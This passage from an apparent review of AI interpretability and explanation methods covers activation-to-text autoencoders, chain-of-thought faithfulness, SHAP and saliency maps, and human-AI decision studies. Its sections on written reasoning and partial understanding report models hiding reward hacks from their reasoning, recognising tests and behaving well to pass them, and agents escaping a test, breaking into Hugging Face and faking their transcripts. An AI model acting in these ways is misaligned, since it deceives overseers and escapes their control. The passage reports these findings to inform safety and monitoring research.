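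To see whether this generalised, the researchers assembled ten groups of three to five similar-looking features. Only one feature in each group affected the model's answer, and they asked Claude Opus 4.7 to rank the features by how likely they were to be that one. A perfect score was 0, and random guessing would average 0.5. Claude scored 0.457, hardly better than guessing, when it saw only the text that activated each feature most, which is how features are usually labelled. It scored 0.355 when it also saw the words that each feature favoured and the later features it was connected to. The researchers had deliberately chosen features that were hard to tell apart, and ten groups is a small sample, but an investigator who relied on labels could easily blame the wrong feature.

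### Turning activations into text

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, used ordinary sentences in place of a list of features. They trained two copies of a language model together. One copy receives an activation from the original model and writes a short text about it. The other sees only the text and tries to rebuild the activation. The researchers score the pair by how much of the variation in activations it recovers:

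share recovered = 1 − (average of ‖h − ĥ‖²) / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

Here h̄ is the average activation. A system that always guessed the average would score 0, and perfect reconstruction would score 1. The trained systems scored between 0.6 and 0.8, so their text left out 20% to 40% of the variation in the layer they described.

Even what they recovered is only partly insight into the model. Before the main training, the researchers taught both copies to work with summaries of what the original model had read so far, and this typically scored 0.3 to 0.4. So a text can score moderately well by describing the input, without revealing what the model did with it. The score also rewards statements for helping to rebuild the activation, not directly for being true.

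The researchers therefore checked some of the texts by intervening. Claude Opus 4.6 was given a line ending in "grab it" and completed the rhyming couplet with a line ending in "rabbit". The text for the line break already mentioned a rabbit, before the model had written any of the second line. The researchers changed the rabbit to a mouse in the text, rebuilt an activation from each version, and added the difference to the model's real activation. This worked about half the time, and the line then usually ended in "mouse" or "house". The model had evidently planned its rhyme, but either the text captured only part of the plan or the plan also lay in parts of the network that the researchers hadn't changed.

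The method also helped researchers work out why early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian, Arabic or another language. The texts mentioned the language well before the model switched to it, and suggested that the model was treating the user as a non-native English speaker. This led the researchers to faulty training examples that paired questions translated into English with answers still in the original language.

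But the texts also contain made-up details. One said that the prompt included a phrase about wearing a white jacket, which it didn't. Anyone can catch that mistake by rereading the prompt, but claims about the model's reasoning are harder to check. According to Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a summary for general readers, the researchers look for themes rather than trusting single claims, and try to confirm what they find by other methods.

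The leading interpretability teams now put less effort into explaining whole networks. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) announced that Google DeepMind's team had turned from ambitious reverse-engineering to more practical problems. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) described a similar change at Anthropic. Anthropic's team has found it difficult to explain a model's mechanisms completely, so it has moved towards safety work that could produce results within 18 months. It has had more success translating activations into text.

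### Can a model explain itself?

Many language models write out their reasoning in plain English before they answer. Unlike most post-hoc explanations, this reasoning can affect the answer, because the model takes its own earlier words as input. But the activations can also carry information that never appears in the words, so the written reasoning is only a possible explanation, and someone has to test whether it is faithful.

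In 2025 Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether a model's written reasoning reveals what decided its answer. They added hints to multiple-choice questions, such as a remark that a professor thought the answer was A, and looked at the cases in which a hint changed the model's answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of those cases and DeepSeek R1 in 39%. These are old models, and the hints were artificial, but the experimenters knew the real cause of the changed answers.

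Another approach is to plant errors in a model's reasoning. If the model works from its written steps, an error in one of them should lead to a wrong answer. Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal (2026), in *Fragile Thoughts*, tried this on 13 models as they solved mathematical problems. Arithmetic errors cut the accuracy of small models by 50–60%, so those models did depend on the written steps. Larger models lost much less accuracy. It's hard to tell from this whether their written reasoning is faithful, because a model that gets past a planted error may have corrected it, or may have worked out the answer without using the written steps.

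Training can also make written reasoning less faithful. In 2026 Google found that a penalty meant to discourage reward hacking had accidentally been applied to a model's written reasoning. Reward hacking means exploiting the grading instead of doing the task, for example by writing code that passes the tests but doesn't solve the problem. Dragan and Popa (2026) report in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* that the model's use of hacking-related words fell by 61% during training, but the share of hacks it didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

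Signs of hacking in the model's solutions rose by 26%, according to a passage from Google's safety report quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026). If that means 26% more hacks, then for every 100 hacks at the start, of which 11 were silent, there were 126 at the end, of which 46 were silent. The hacks that weren't silent would have fallen from 89 to 80, so someone who judged the model by its reasoning would have thought the problem was shrinking.

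The passage also describes a comparable run in which the training process no longer had access to the reasoning. The model's reasoning still included mentions of its hacks about as often as before, which suggests that the penalty caused the hacks to go unmentioned. The evidence comes from one small run that wasn't part of any production model. Google cites this evidence as an example of why it doesn't penalise what models write in their reasoning.

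Newer models may also need to write out less of their reasoning. Lindsey says that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI has found the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra less useful for monitoring than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. A hospital or lender that relied on a model's written reasons could therefore find them less informative after an upgrade, even if the answers improved.

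### Is partial understanding enough?

Optimists point out that an incomplete explanation can still catch a problem. In Anthropic's existing tests for harmful or deceptive behaviour, Claude Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved 0% of the time. Nanda and colleagues report that researchers found the model had become better at recognising tests and was behaving well to pass them. The researchers identified one pattern in its activations that was associated with being tested. When they subtracted that pattern, the rate of bad behaviour rose to about 8%. Some of the rise could be a side effect of altering the activations, but the 0% was clearly not a safe guide to how the model would behave in use.

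The text-writing method gives similar warnings. Anthropic used it to find signs that Claude suspected a test in 16% of runs of one safety test, though Claude never said so there, and on 26% of the problems in a coding benchmark. In real conversations the figure was under 1%. Nobody can check directly whether Claude suspected a test, but that low figure suggests that the method doesn't produce these signs for every kind of input.

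Written reasoning can be useful even though it leaves things out. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped from a cybersecurity test and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Henry (2026), in *Unread, Not Unreadable*, quotes OpenAI's statement that its system for monitoring written reasoning would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in if it had been running. But the outside evaluator METR found that the agents had looked for ways to alter their own transcripts, and that about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated contained successfully faked passages. Those fakes were small, but METR couldn't rule out having missed better ones.

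Sceptics reply that a tool that detects only some of what happens in a network can reveal a problem but can't rule one out. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues note that sparse autoencoders have unpredictable gaps in what they cover. Their own method leaves out at least a fifth of the variation in the activations it describes, and the missing part could be small but still decisive for the answer.

Anthropic researchers trained a model to have a hidden motive and had automated auditors look for it. When the auditors had no access to the data that had instilled the motive, they succeeded less than 3% of the time without the text-writing method and 12% to 15% of the time with it. At least 85% of the audits that used the method still failed.

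Suppose that one model in ten has a hidden motive, and that an audit finds it 15% of the time and never raises a false alarm. Finding a motive would prove the model has one, but if the audit finds nothing, the chance of a hidden motive is still (0.1 × 0.85) / (0.1 × 0.85 + 0.9), or 8.6%, only slightly below the original 10%. Repeating the audit would help only if later attempts didn't miss the motive for the same reasons.

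Anthropic already uses tools that turn activations into text as the basis for monitors on models in use, but Lindsey says that they aren't yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. Optimists and sceptics disagree less about the tools than about what the tools need to do. A lender checking whether its network penalised gambling could look for a gambling feature, suppress it and see whether the predicted chance of default fell. But to promise that the network used no stand-in for an applicant's religion, the lender would also have to account for everything its tools had missed.

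## Do after-the-fact explanations describe the model truthfully?

Looking for concepts inside a network requires its weights and a lot of skilled work. Most people who want an explanation of one decision use simpler tools called local post-hoc explanation methods, which treat the model as a formula and report which inputs mattered in that case. These methods can be applied to almost any model, and *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2026) describes them as currently the most prominent way to get an explanation.

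### Counterfactuals, LIME and gradients

Suppose a lender's model approves a loan only if the applicant has a high income and has never missed a payment. Half of all applicants have a high income, half have never missed a payment, and the two are independent. The model outputs 1 for "approve" and 0 for "refuse". It refuses an applicant who has a high income but missed a payment.

A counterfactual explanation describes a similar case that gets the opposite answer, here an applicant with the same income and no missed payment. Ideally it is the closest such case, but real models have too many inputs for software to check every combination, so the software searches for a while and returns a close case that may not be the closest.

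LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations) fits a simple formula to the model's behaviour around one case. The software makes up variants of the applicant, runs the model on each, and gives more weight to variants that resemble her. It then fits a weighted sum to the results and reports the slopes. Suppose that each difference from the applicant halves a variant's weight:

| Variant | Weight | Model's output |
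| --- | --- | --- |
| High income, missed payment (the applicant) | 1 | 0 |
| High income, clean record | 1/2 | 1 |
| Low income, missed payment | 1/2 | 0 |
| Low income, clean record | 1/4 | 0 |

The best-fitting formula has a slope of 0.33 for a high income and 0.67 for a clean record. If each difference cut the weight to a tenth instead, the slopes would be 0.09 and 0.91. The model is the same in both cases, but the analyst has changed what counts as similar. With more inputs, LIME has to sample variants at random, so two runs can also give different answers. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) lists this instability among LIME's drawbacks.

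Gradient methods use the slope of the model's score S with respect to each input, ∂S/∂x, which comes from the same calculus that attackers use to build adversarial examples. For an image this gives one number per pixel, and software can display the numbers as a heat map, or saliency map. Raw gradient maps are noisy, so researchers have developed several variants:

- SmoothGrad adds random noise to many copies of the image and averages their gradients.
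- Guided backpropagation throws away negative slopes while working back through the network.
- Grad-CAM uses the last layer that still keeps track of position, and highlights the coarse regions that raised the score.
- Integrated Gradients adds up the slopes along a straight path from a baseline x̄, such as a black image, to the real input x.

For input j, Integrated Gradients computes:

IG_j = (x_j − x̄_j) · ∫₀¹ ∂S/∂x_j (x̄ + α(x − x̄)) dα

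Suppose a model's score rises steadily from 0 to 1 as income goes from zero to $50,000, then stays at 1. For someone who earns $100,000, the gradient is 0, because it measures the effect of a small change in income, which wouldn't change the score. Integrated Gradients with a baseline of zero income gives 1, which is also correct, because it measures income's contribution relative to that baseline, and income accounts for the entire score.

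### SHAP, worked through

SHAP borrows a method from game theory for dividing a payout among players. It divides up the gap between the model's output for one applicant and its average output for everyone. Let v(J) be the average output when the facts in the set J are fixed at the applicant's values and the other facts vary as they do among all applicants. With d facts in total, the score for fact j is:

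Φ_j = Σ |J|! · (d − |J| − 1)! / d! · [v(J with j) − v(J)]

The sum runs over every set J that leaves out j. The fraction weights each term so that the sum equals the average change from fixing j, taken over every possible order of fixing the facts one at a time.

The average output with nothing fixed is 0.25, because a quarter of applicants have both a high income and a clean record. For the applicant with a high income and a missed payment, the average is 0.5 when only her income is fixed and 0 when the missed payment is fixed, whatever her income.

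| Order | Change due to income | Change due to the missed payment |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Income, then missed payment | 0.5 − 0.25 = +0.25 | 0 − 0.5 = −0.5 |
| Missed payment, then income | 0 − 0 = 0 | 0 − 0.25 = −0.25 |
| Average (SHAP score) | +0.125 | −0.375 |

The scores add up exactly to the model's output: 0.25 + 0.125 − 0.375 = 0. With 20 facts, there would be over a million sets to average over, so software often estimates the scores from a sample of them.

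The arithmetic is correct, but the +0.125 is easy to misread. The model refuses everyone who has missed a payment, so a different income would not change the applicant's result, but she might conclude from the +0.125 that a higher income would help her or a lower one would hurt. Her income helps only on average, across imagined applicants who include people with clean records.

### What a score leaves open

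An applicant can't always tell from a SHAP score whether a drop in income would change a model's decision. Suppose two models look only at income, which comes in four equally common bands. Model A approves bands 1 and 4, and model B approves bands 3 and 4. Each approves half of all applicants, so its average output is 0.5, counting approval as 1 and refusal as 0. Both approve an applicant in band 4, and her income gets a SHAP score of 1 − 0.5 = +0.5 under both. If her income fell to band 3, model A would refuse her and model B would still approve her.

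*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves a general version of this for every scoring method that is complete and linear. A method is complete if its scores add up to the gap between the output and the average output. It is linear if, when the model just adds up a separate function of each input, each input's score depends only on its own function. SHAP and Integrated Gradients have both properties.

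Take any two ways that a model might respond to small changes in one input, such as rising and falling. If the range of possible models is rich enough, as it is for ordinary neural networks, it includes one model of each kind that give that input the same score. So any test that uses only the scores satisfies:

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

Here sensitivity is the lowest chance of detecting the behaviour across all models that have it, and specificity is the lowest chance of correctly ruling it out across all models that don't. Someone who ignored the scores and flipped a coin would do just as well, getting 0.5 for both.

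The theorem covers the worst case, and networks trained in the ordinary way might behave better. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore trained ten networks on each of eight standard datasets, five of tables (one about credit approval) and three of images. They tested whether explanation methods could tell if raising an input would raise the output, and if the output was sensitive to that input at all. SHAP and Integrated Gradients did about as well as guessing in almost every experiment. Plain gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better on tables, but not reliably. On images every method was close to guessing, although that test used single pixels, and people don't read heat maps one pixel at a time.

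Bilodeau and colleagues recommend querying the model directly. The applicant in band 4 could learn what she wants to know from one extra run, with her income set to band 3. Harder questions need more runs. For ten inputs and a model whose output can't change too abruptly, they calculate that about 20,000 runs would detect a dependence over 90% of the time with no false alarms. That is feasible for a lender, but the number of runs grows exponentially with the number of inputs.

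### When an explanation rules something out

Günther and colleagues use a less demanding test. They ask whether an explanation reveals anything about how the model treats other cases, beyond what the prediction already shows.

Their definition starts from F, the set of all models that the user considers possible. Once she knows the prediction for her own case, only the models that make that prediction are left (F_predict). Once she has the explanation, only the models that would also produce that explanation are left (F_explain). The explanation is informative if, for a random sample S of other cases, there is some chance that the second set allows fewer patterns of predictions:

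Pr(F_explain on S is smaller than F_predict on S) > 0

In the example with income bands, eight possible models approve band 4, because a model can approve or refuse each of the other three bands. A score of +0.5 is informative because it narrows these to the three models that approve exactly one other band. But one of those three approves band 3 and two refuse it, so the applicant still can't tell whether the model would approve band 3. Günther and colleagues stress that an explanation must be informative to be useful, but that being informative is not enough.

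Even so, common methods often fall short of this standard. The table shows their main results, including those for anchors. An anchor is a rule, such as "income above $40,000 and no missed payment", together with the share of matching cases for which the model gives the same answer.

| Explanation | Uninformative if the model could be | Informative if |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gradient | any smooth function, even one with a cap on its slope | the slope is capped and can't change quickly |
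| SHAP | a decision tree of any depth | the tree's depth has a known limit |
| Anchor with exceptions | a decision tree of any depth | the tree's depth has a known limit |
| Anchor without exceptions | – | the model is any decision tree |
| Some counterfactual | a tree of any depth or any continuous function | the tree's depth has a known limit |
| The closest counterfactual | – | the model is any tree or continuous function |

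The proofs of the negative results rely on the fact that a model can behave differently in tiny regions than it does elsewhere. A smooth function can have any slope at the applicant's exact position and return to its earlier path just beyond it, so its slope there reveals nothing about other cases. Proving the result for SHAP is harder because SHAP uses a much wider range of cases. But it depends only on the model's average output and its outputs for cases that share at least one exact value with the applicant. A deep enough tree can put a tiny box around each sampled case that shares no values with her and give it any prediction, while keeping her SHAP scores the same. The same method works for any finite number of explanations, so collecting more of them doesn't help.

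A limit on depth prevents this because a tree of depth K has at most 2^K endpoints, and a large enough sample uses them all. But the limit helps in practice only if it is low. A tree of depth 5 has at most 32 endpoints, while one of depth 30 can have over a billion. If each of the lender's 500 boosted trees had depth 6, they could be combined into one tree of depth at most 3,000. The theorem would still apply, but its proof would need a sample far larger than any population of borrowers.

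SHAP scores and gradients may still be useful for a typical model, because the definition behind the negative results counts only what a user can rule out with certainty. Someone with good reason to think that a network is fairly smooth could draw probable conclusions from its gradient. Günther and colleagues leave such inferences to future work, and their theorems cover only data in tables. But the near-chance results of Bilodeau and colleagues suggest that ordinary training alone doesn't solve the problem for SHAP.

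Correlated inputs cause further problems. If every high earner also spends a lot, SHAP still averages over imaginary high earners who spend little, and nothing in the training data determines what the model predicts for them. One model could use only income and another only spending. Both would make the same prediction for each real applicant, yet SHAP would assign all the importance to income in the first model and to spending in the second. Each set of scores is faithful to its own model, but a lender that read them as facts about borrowers would be misled. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) studies such differences between models that make the same predictions. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves that scores for single inputs can't capture some very simple functions of correlated inputs, and that scores for groups of inputs can.

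### Do heat maps depend on what the network learned?

A heat map that highlights the bird in a photograph can look convincing without reflecting what the network has learned. A simple edge detector, which has no knowledge of birds, would also highlight the bird's outline. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, therefore tested whether heat maps change when a network loses what it has learned. They replaced the weights of Inception v3, an image classifier trained on ImageNet, with random numbers in 17 stages, starting from the output end, and drew new maps at each stage. They did the same with smaller networks trained on pictures of handwritten digits and clothes.

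Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed because their maps changed substantially. Guided backpropagation failed because its maps stayed almost the same even when every weight was random, and they closely resembled the output of an edge detector. Integrated Gradients gave a mixed result. The bird's outline was still visible after several stages of randomization, but which pixels counted for or against the prediction became random almost immediately. The outline remains because the method multiplies each slope by the pixel's distance from the baseline, so the picture is visible in the map even if the slopes are meaningless.

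In a second test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the training labels and trained networks to memorise them. These networks got over 95% of the training examples right but did no better than chance on new ones. For a picture of a zero, guided backpropagation still highlighted most of the digit, though the network had learned nothing about what distinguishes a zero from other digits.

Newer experiments gave similar results for Grad-CAM but worse ones for SmoothGrad. *FedXCrop* (2026) tested both methods on a network that detects crop diseases, using 40 apple images. It measured the rank correlation between the maps before and after randomisation, where 1 means the same ranking of pixels and 0 means no relation. With only the final classifier randomised, the correlation was 0.39 for Grad-CAM and 0.75 for SmoothGrad. With one more block of layers randomised, SmoothGrad's correlation was 0.81,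 and it fell to between 0.20 and 0.32 only when earlier layers were randomised too.

Researchers disagree about how much these tests show. In *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (2022), Binder, Weber and colleagues point out that a method that produced random noise would pass easily, because its maps would never resemble each other. They also argue that a faithful map should stay partly the same, because randomising the later layers can't make the network respond to something the early layers ignore, such as the surface of a lake. SmoothGrad's 0.75 may therefore be partly legitimate. When Binder and colleagues blurred patches of an image and measured the effect on the output, guided backpropagation matched the results better than plain gradients did. It also passed a modified randomisation test in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021), which used pictures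 of several objects where only one determined the label.

So failing the original test isn't conclusive, and passing it shows little about a method's value. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) calls such checks necessary but not sufficient, since a method can pass them and still be useless for any practical task.

### Can a heat map warn a doctor about a mistake?

Hospitals might hope that doctors will know to ignore a network's diagnosis if they can see that it used the wrong part of an X-ray. *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* (Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria, 2026) tested this on 303,768 decisions from each of two networks. The networks, a DenseNet-121 and a newer type called a vision transformer, were trained on X-rays from one US hospital, then tested at that hospital, at Stanford and at two hospitals in Hanoi. There were many mistakes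 to catch, since between 47% and 66% of the networks' positive findings were false alarms.

They measured how strongly each Grad-CAM map was concentrated on the chest, and whether this separated correct findings from false alarms. They compared it with the network's own confidence, meaning how far its score was above the cut-off. These are the AUROCs for DenseNet (guessing gets 0.5):

| Test site | Concentration on the chest | Network's confidence |
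| --- | --- | --- |
| Training hospital | 0.484 | 0.646 |
| Stanford | 0.487 | 0.607 |
| Hanoi | 0.618 | 0.685 |

The maps were useless at the first two sites and somewhat useful in Hanoi, but confidence was more useful at every site. If doctors in Hanoi had kept only the half of the findings with the highest confidence, the share of false alarms would have fallen from 57% to 42%, compared with 50% if they had kept the half whose maps were most concentrated on the chest. Combining the two measures, with weights set at the training hospital, never raised the AUROC by more than about 0.01 for either network, and it slightly lowered DenseNet's in Hanoi.

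These maps had passed the randomisation test, so they did depend on what the networks had learned. They may even have been faithful. If a network used the right part of a lung but gave the wrong answer, a faithful map would still look reassuring. The measure was also crude, since it only distinguished the chest from the rest of the image. In a stricter test, the hottest point of DenseNet's map fell inside the radiologists' outline 57.5% of the time, compared with 88.8% for points chosen by other radiologists. Even a miss doesn't show that the map was wrong, because the network may have used something outside the outline.

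### When the methods disagree

Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists who used after-the-fact explanation methods at work. Of them, 22 almost always used several methods on the same prediction, and 21 had often found that the explanations disagreed. One described a loan refusal in which a bankruptcy pushed the model towards refusal according to one method and away from it according to another.

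Krishna and colleagues then compared six explanation methods on four datasets. One dataset had seven facts about each of 4,937 criminal defendants. In 10 of the 15 pairs of methods, the two methods ranked these facts in partly opposite orders for several defendants. For a model that sorts news sentences by topic, they compared each method's top 11 words. For most pairs, less than 10% of the words appeared at the same rank in both lists.

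On photographs, agreement between explanation methods depended on whether they scored large patches or single pixels. LIME and a version of SHAP agreed well when both scored the same large patches, with a rank correlation of 0.90. Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad, which score single pixels, had a correlation of 0.001.

Explanation methods can disagree without any of them being wrong, because they answer different questions. For the applicant with a high income and a missed payment, LIME gives income a slope of 0.33 or 0.09, SHAP gives it +0.125, and the counterfactual doesn't mention it. All of these are correct, but someone who reads each of them as "how much income mattered" has to choose one. When Krishna and colleagues showed conflicting explanations to academics and data scientists, in 86% of responses the participants either used an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method,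 or said they had no way to decide.

Researchers have looked for a neutral way to settle such conflicts. One approach, ROAR, removes the inputs that an explanation method ranks highest, retrains the model and checks how much accuracy it loses. According to *Explanation Stability Is a Property of the Model Method Pair* (2026), many popular methods did no better on this test than random rankings, and the order of the methods changed with the dataset. Similarly, *AGOP-IxG* (2026) found that no single method was best across different kinds of tabular data.

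Another approach is to test explanation methods on artificial data, built so that the right answer is known. Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti (2026), in *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods*, did this for simple images, tables and time series. They removed one component at a time, such as a bird's wings, and took the change in the model's output as that component's true importance. They report significant limitations in the nine widely used methods they tested.

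But a feature's true importance also depends on how importance is defined. If it is measured by whether the decision changes when the applicant's high income is replaced with a low one, her income has zero importance, because the model would still refuse her. SHAP's +0.125 would then count as an error, although it is exactly what SHAP is meant to compute.

### What defenders say

Günther and colleagues accept uninformative explanations as a useful rule of thumb for exploring data and finding bugs. If a heat map suggests that a skin network relies on ink, an engineer can remove the ink from some photographs and run the network again. If the lead is false, the engineer loses only an afternoon. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) similarly treats explanations as signals to use alongside other checks. An applicant who has only the explanation can't run those checks, and whoever supplies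 it can manipulate it to make the model look better than it is.

Another defence, from Schuster and Boge's *How can we trust opaque systems?* (2025), is that an explanation deserves more trust if different methods produce it under similar conditions. They add that each method must first give consistent results by itself, and that even then all the methods can agree and be wrong.

Agreement is also weak evidence if the methods use the same mathematics. In the example with income bands, every complete method must give the band 4 applicant's income a score of +0.5 under both models, because income is the only input and must account for the entire gap. Ten such methods would agree, and she would still not know what happens in band 3. Krishna and colleagues found the strongest agreement between closely related methods, such as plain gradients and SmoothGrad.

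Which methods agree also depends on the model. Chapagai and colleagues compared how strongly each method's explanations concentrated on the chest. For DenseNet, Grad-CAM and SHAP agreed well, but LIME differed from both. For the vision transformer, LIME and SHAP agreed, and Grad-CAM differed. A hospital that had learned to trust one pair of methods might therefore have to reassess that trust after changing its network.

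*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* trains networks so that different explanation methods give similar explanations of them. This spares users some confusion, but it doesn't by itself make those explanations more faithful to the network.

The most promising reply is to supply a guarantee about the model with each explanation. Suppose a lender tells a refused applicant that with an income of $45,000 her predicted chance of default would be 8%, below the cutoff of 10%. This explanation covers only one income, and the model could still refuse her at $46,000. If the lender can also prove that the prediction never changes by more than half a percentage point for each $1,000 of income, she knows that she would qualify at any income from $41,000 to $49,000, with everything else unchanged. Günther and colleagues prove that counterfactual explanations like this one become informative when they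 come with the model's score and this kind of limit on how fast it can change.

The guarantee has to be true of the model, so the lender may have to restrict the model when building it. Some training methods that make networks more robust restrict them in a similar way and tend to produce gradients that people can interpret. Günther and colleagues conjecture that a model can have useful local explanations for every case only if it is already simple. If they are right, a lender that wants to give every refused applicant a reliable explanation can't wait until after training to plan for it.

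## Do explanations help people make better decisions?

Lenders and hospitals often show a model's advice to a person who makes the final decision. They hope an explanation will help that person recognise and overrule bad advice, but even a faithful explanation may not prevent mistakes. In tests on many thousands of people, explanations improved accuracy only slightly on average. They often made people more likely to follow the model, whether or not it was right.

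### Trust, prediction, catching errors and accuracy

An explanation could increase a loan officer's trust in a model, help her predict its output, help her catch its errors, or make her final decisions more accurate. It can do any one of these without the others. Suppose the model's advice is right with probability a, and the officer follows a share c of the right advice and a share w of the wrong advice. If every decision is a yes or a no, overruling wrong advice gives the right answer, so:

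accuracy = a · c + (1 − a) · (1 − w)

Here are some invented figures for a model that is right 84% of the time:

| What the officer sees | Right advice she follows | Wrong advice she follows | Her accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Advice only | 94% | 50% | 87.0% |
| An explanation that makes all advice more convincing | 98% | 54% | 89.7% |
| An explanation that makes wrong advice especially convincing | 96% | 60% | 87.0% |
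| An explanation that exposes errors | 94% | 30% | 90.2% |

An explanation that only made all advice more convincing would raise her accuracy by 2.7 points, even though she would catch fewer of the model's errors. The lender might get the same gain by telling her to trust the model more. To test whether people have become better at spotting mistakes, experimenters have to include wrong advice and analyze those cases separately. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* reports a gain from an experiment in which all the advice was correct, so anything that made participants agree with it more often would have raised their accuracy.

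Trust is even harder to interpret. *Cognitive Decision Intelligence Framework for Explainable AI Systems*, a review of 229 texts, reports that researchers usually measure trust with questionnaires but measure reliance by what people do. Questionnaire answers and behavior can differ a lot. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), how much people said they relied on an AI accounted for only 18% of the variation in how much they followed its advice.

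More trust is not always better, because people should trust good advice more than bad advice. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, a 2026 review, found ten studies of how explanations affect clinicians' attitudes to AI. Explanations raised trust in four studies, lowered it in three and made no difference in three. Some of the drops happened when the AI explained incorrect advice, which clinicians should trust less.

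### How large is the average gain?

Haag (2026), in *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, combined 33 studies in which people chose between fixed answers. The most useful comparison, covering 7,706 participants, is between AI advice with and without an explanation. Explanations improved performance by 0.09 standard deviations (95% interval 0.01 to 0.16), which would move a typical participant from the 50th percentile of the group without explanations to about the 54th.

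Even this estimate may be too high. The gain was 0.28 in the studies with the highest risk of bias and 0.05 in those with the lowest, which is not significantly different from zero. AI advice with an explanation beat no advice by 0.52, so most of the benefit seems to come from the advice rather than the explanation. Haag found no significant difference between explanations that used scores for each input, counterfactuals or similar past cases.

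*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) analyzed 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. People working with an AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 worse than either the people or the AI alone, whichever was better. Whether the AI gave explanations made no significant difference to either result. This is weaker evidence about explanations than Haag's, because experiments with and without explanations also differ in their tasks and participants. But the paper does show that in many experiments, an explanation that helps people only brings them closer to the accuracy they would get by letting the AI decide.

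### House prices with the model in plain view

Most of the explanations in Haag's analysis are post-hoc, and an interpretable model might help people more. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) tested this in four experiments with 3,800 people, who estimated apartment prices with a model's help. The model was a weighted sum, much like the lender's scorecard, and added $350,000 for each bathroom and $1,000 for each square foot. People used a version with either two inputs or eight, and saw either the weights or only the predictions. The researchers chose apartments for which both versions gave the same predictions, apart from one unusual case, so any other differences between the groups had to come from how the model was presented.

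In the first experiment, people who saw the two-input model's weights were the best at guessing its output. They also said they were slightly more confident in it than people who saw the eight-input model as a black box. But they didn't follow its advice any more closely, and their own price estimates were no better. On ordinary apartments, people in every group would have done better on average by copying the model. Those who saw all eight weights were the worst of the four groups at guessing both the model's output and the price, which suggests that scorecards with many rows may work poorly too.

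The researchers also included a one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms, which the model priced far too high because it added the full value of each bathroom. Seeing the model's weights helped people predict its prices, but people who could see them corrected this error less than people who couldn't. They also corrected it less in a second experiment with lower, more typical US prices.

The likely reason is that the weights distracted people from the odd apartment. In the fourth experiment, a message pointing out the unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms removed the disadvantage. There was also no disadvantage in the third experiment, where people wrote down their own estimates before seeing the model.

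Transparency did help the researchers catch the error. They could tell from the weights that the model would overvalue bathrooms, and they designed the test apartment accordingly. A readable scorecard could similarly help a lender's analysts find flaws before using it, but might not help a loan officer notice them during a working day. However, the participants were online workers with no training in property valuation, and experienced loan officers might do better.

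### Why a plausible explanation can make people check less

In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) noticed that earlier studies had mostly tested AI systems much more accurate than their users, so they chose tasks on which people and the AI were about equally good. Online workers judged whether 50 reviews of beers or books were positive, or answered 20 logic questions from a law school admission test. Everyone with AI help saw the AI's answer and confidence. Some also saw an explanation, which was highlighted text for the reviews and a short written argument for the logic questions. Each group had about 100 people.

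On the beer reviews, people working alone got 82% right and the AI got 84%. People who saw the AI's answer and confidence got 89%. When LIME also highlighted the words behind the answer, they got 88%, a difference that could easily be chance. Explanations brought no significant gain on the other tasks either. On the beer reviews and logic questions, explaining the AI's answer tended to help when the answer was right and hurt when it was wrong, and the two effects roughly cancelled out.

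People liked the explanations anyway. Among those judging beer reviews, 70% of people who saw expert-written explanations found the AI's help useful, compared with 57% of people who saw only its answer and confidence. A company relying on user surveys would have thought the explanations were a success.

Bansal and colleagues describe how an explanation might mislead someone. For example, a review opens with praise and ends with a complaint, and the AI calls it positive and highlights the praise. The highlight gives the reader a good reason to agree, so they stop reading before they reach the complaint. Nothing about the highlight looks suspicious, because it accurately describes part of the review.

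It can be reasonable to stop checking. Checking takes effort and helps only if the advice is wrong. The workers earned 5 cents for each correct review, and the AI was wrong on 16% of them, so checking was worth at most 0.16 × 5 = 0.8 cents per review, leaving aside bonuses for high overall scores. If a plausible explanation convinces someone that the chance of an error is only 5%, checking seems worth at most 0.25 cents. *Which explanations do clinicians prefer?* uses "white box paradox" to mean the unwarranted trust that persuasive explanations of wrong advice can produce.

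Bansal and colleagues tried to counter this by also showing the case for the alternative answer whenever the AI was unsure. People agreed less with its uncertain answers, but their accuracy didn't rise significantly, possibly because doubting an answer isn't enough to work out the right one, especially on a logic question with four options.

### Doctors and misleading models

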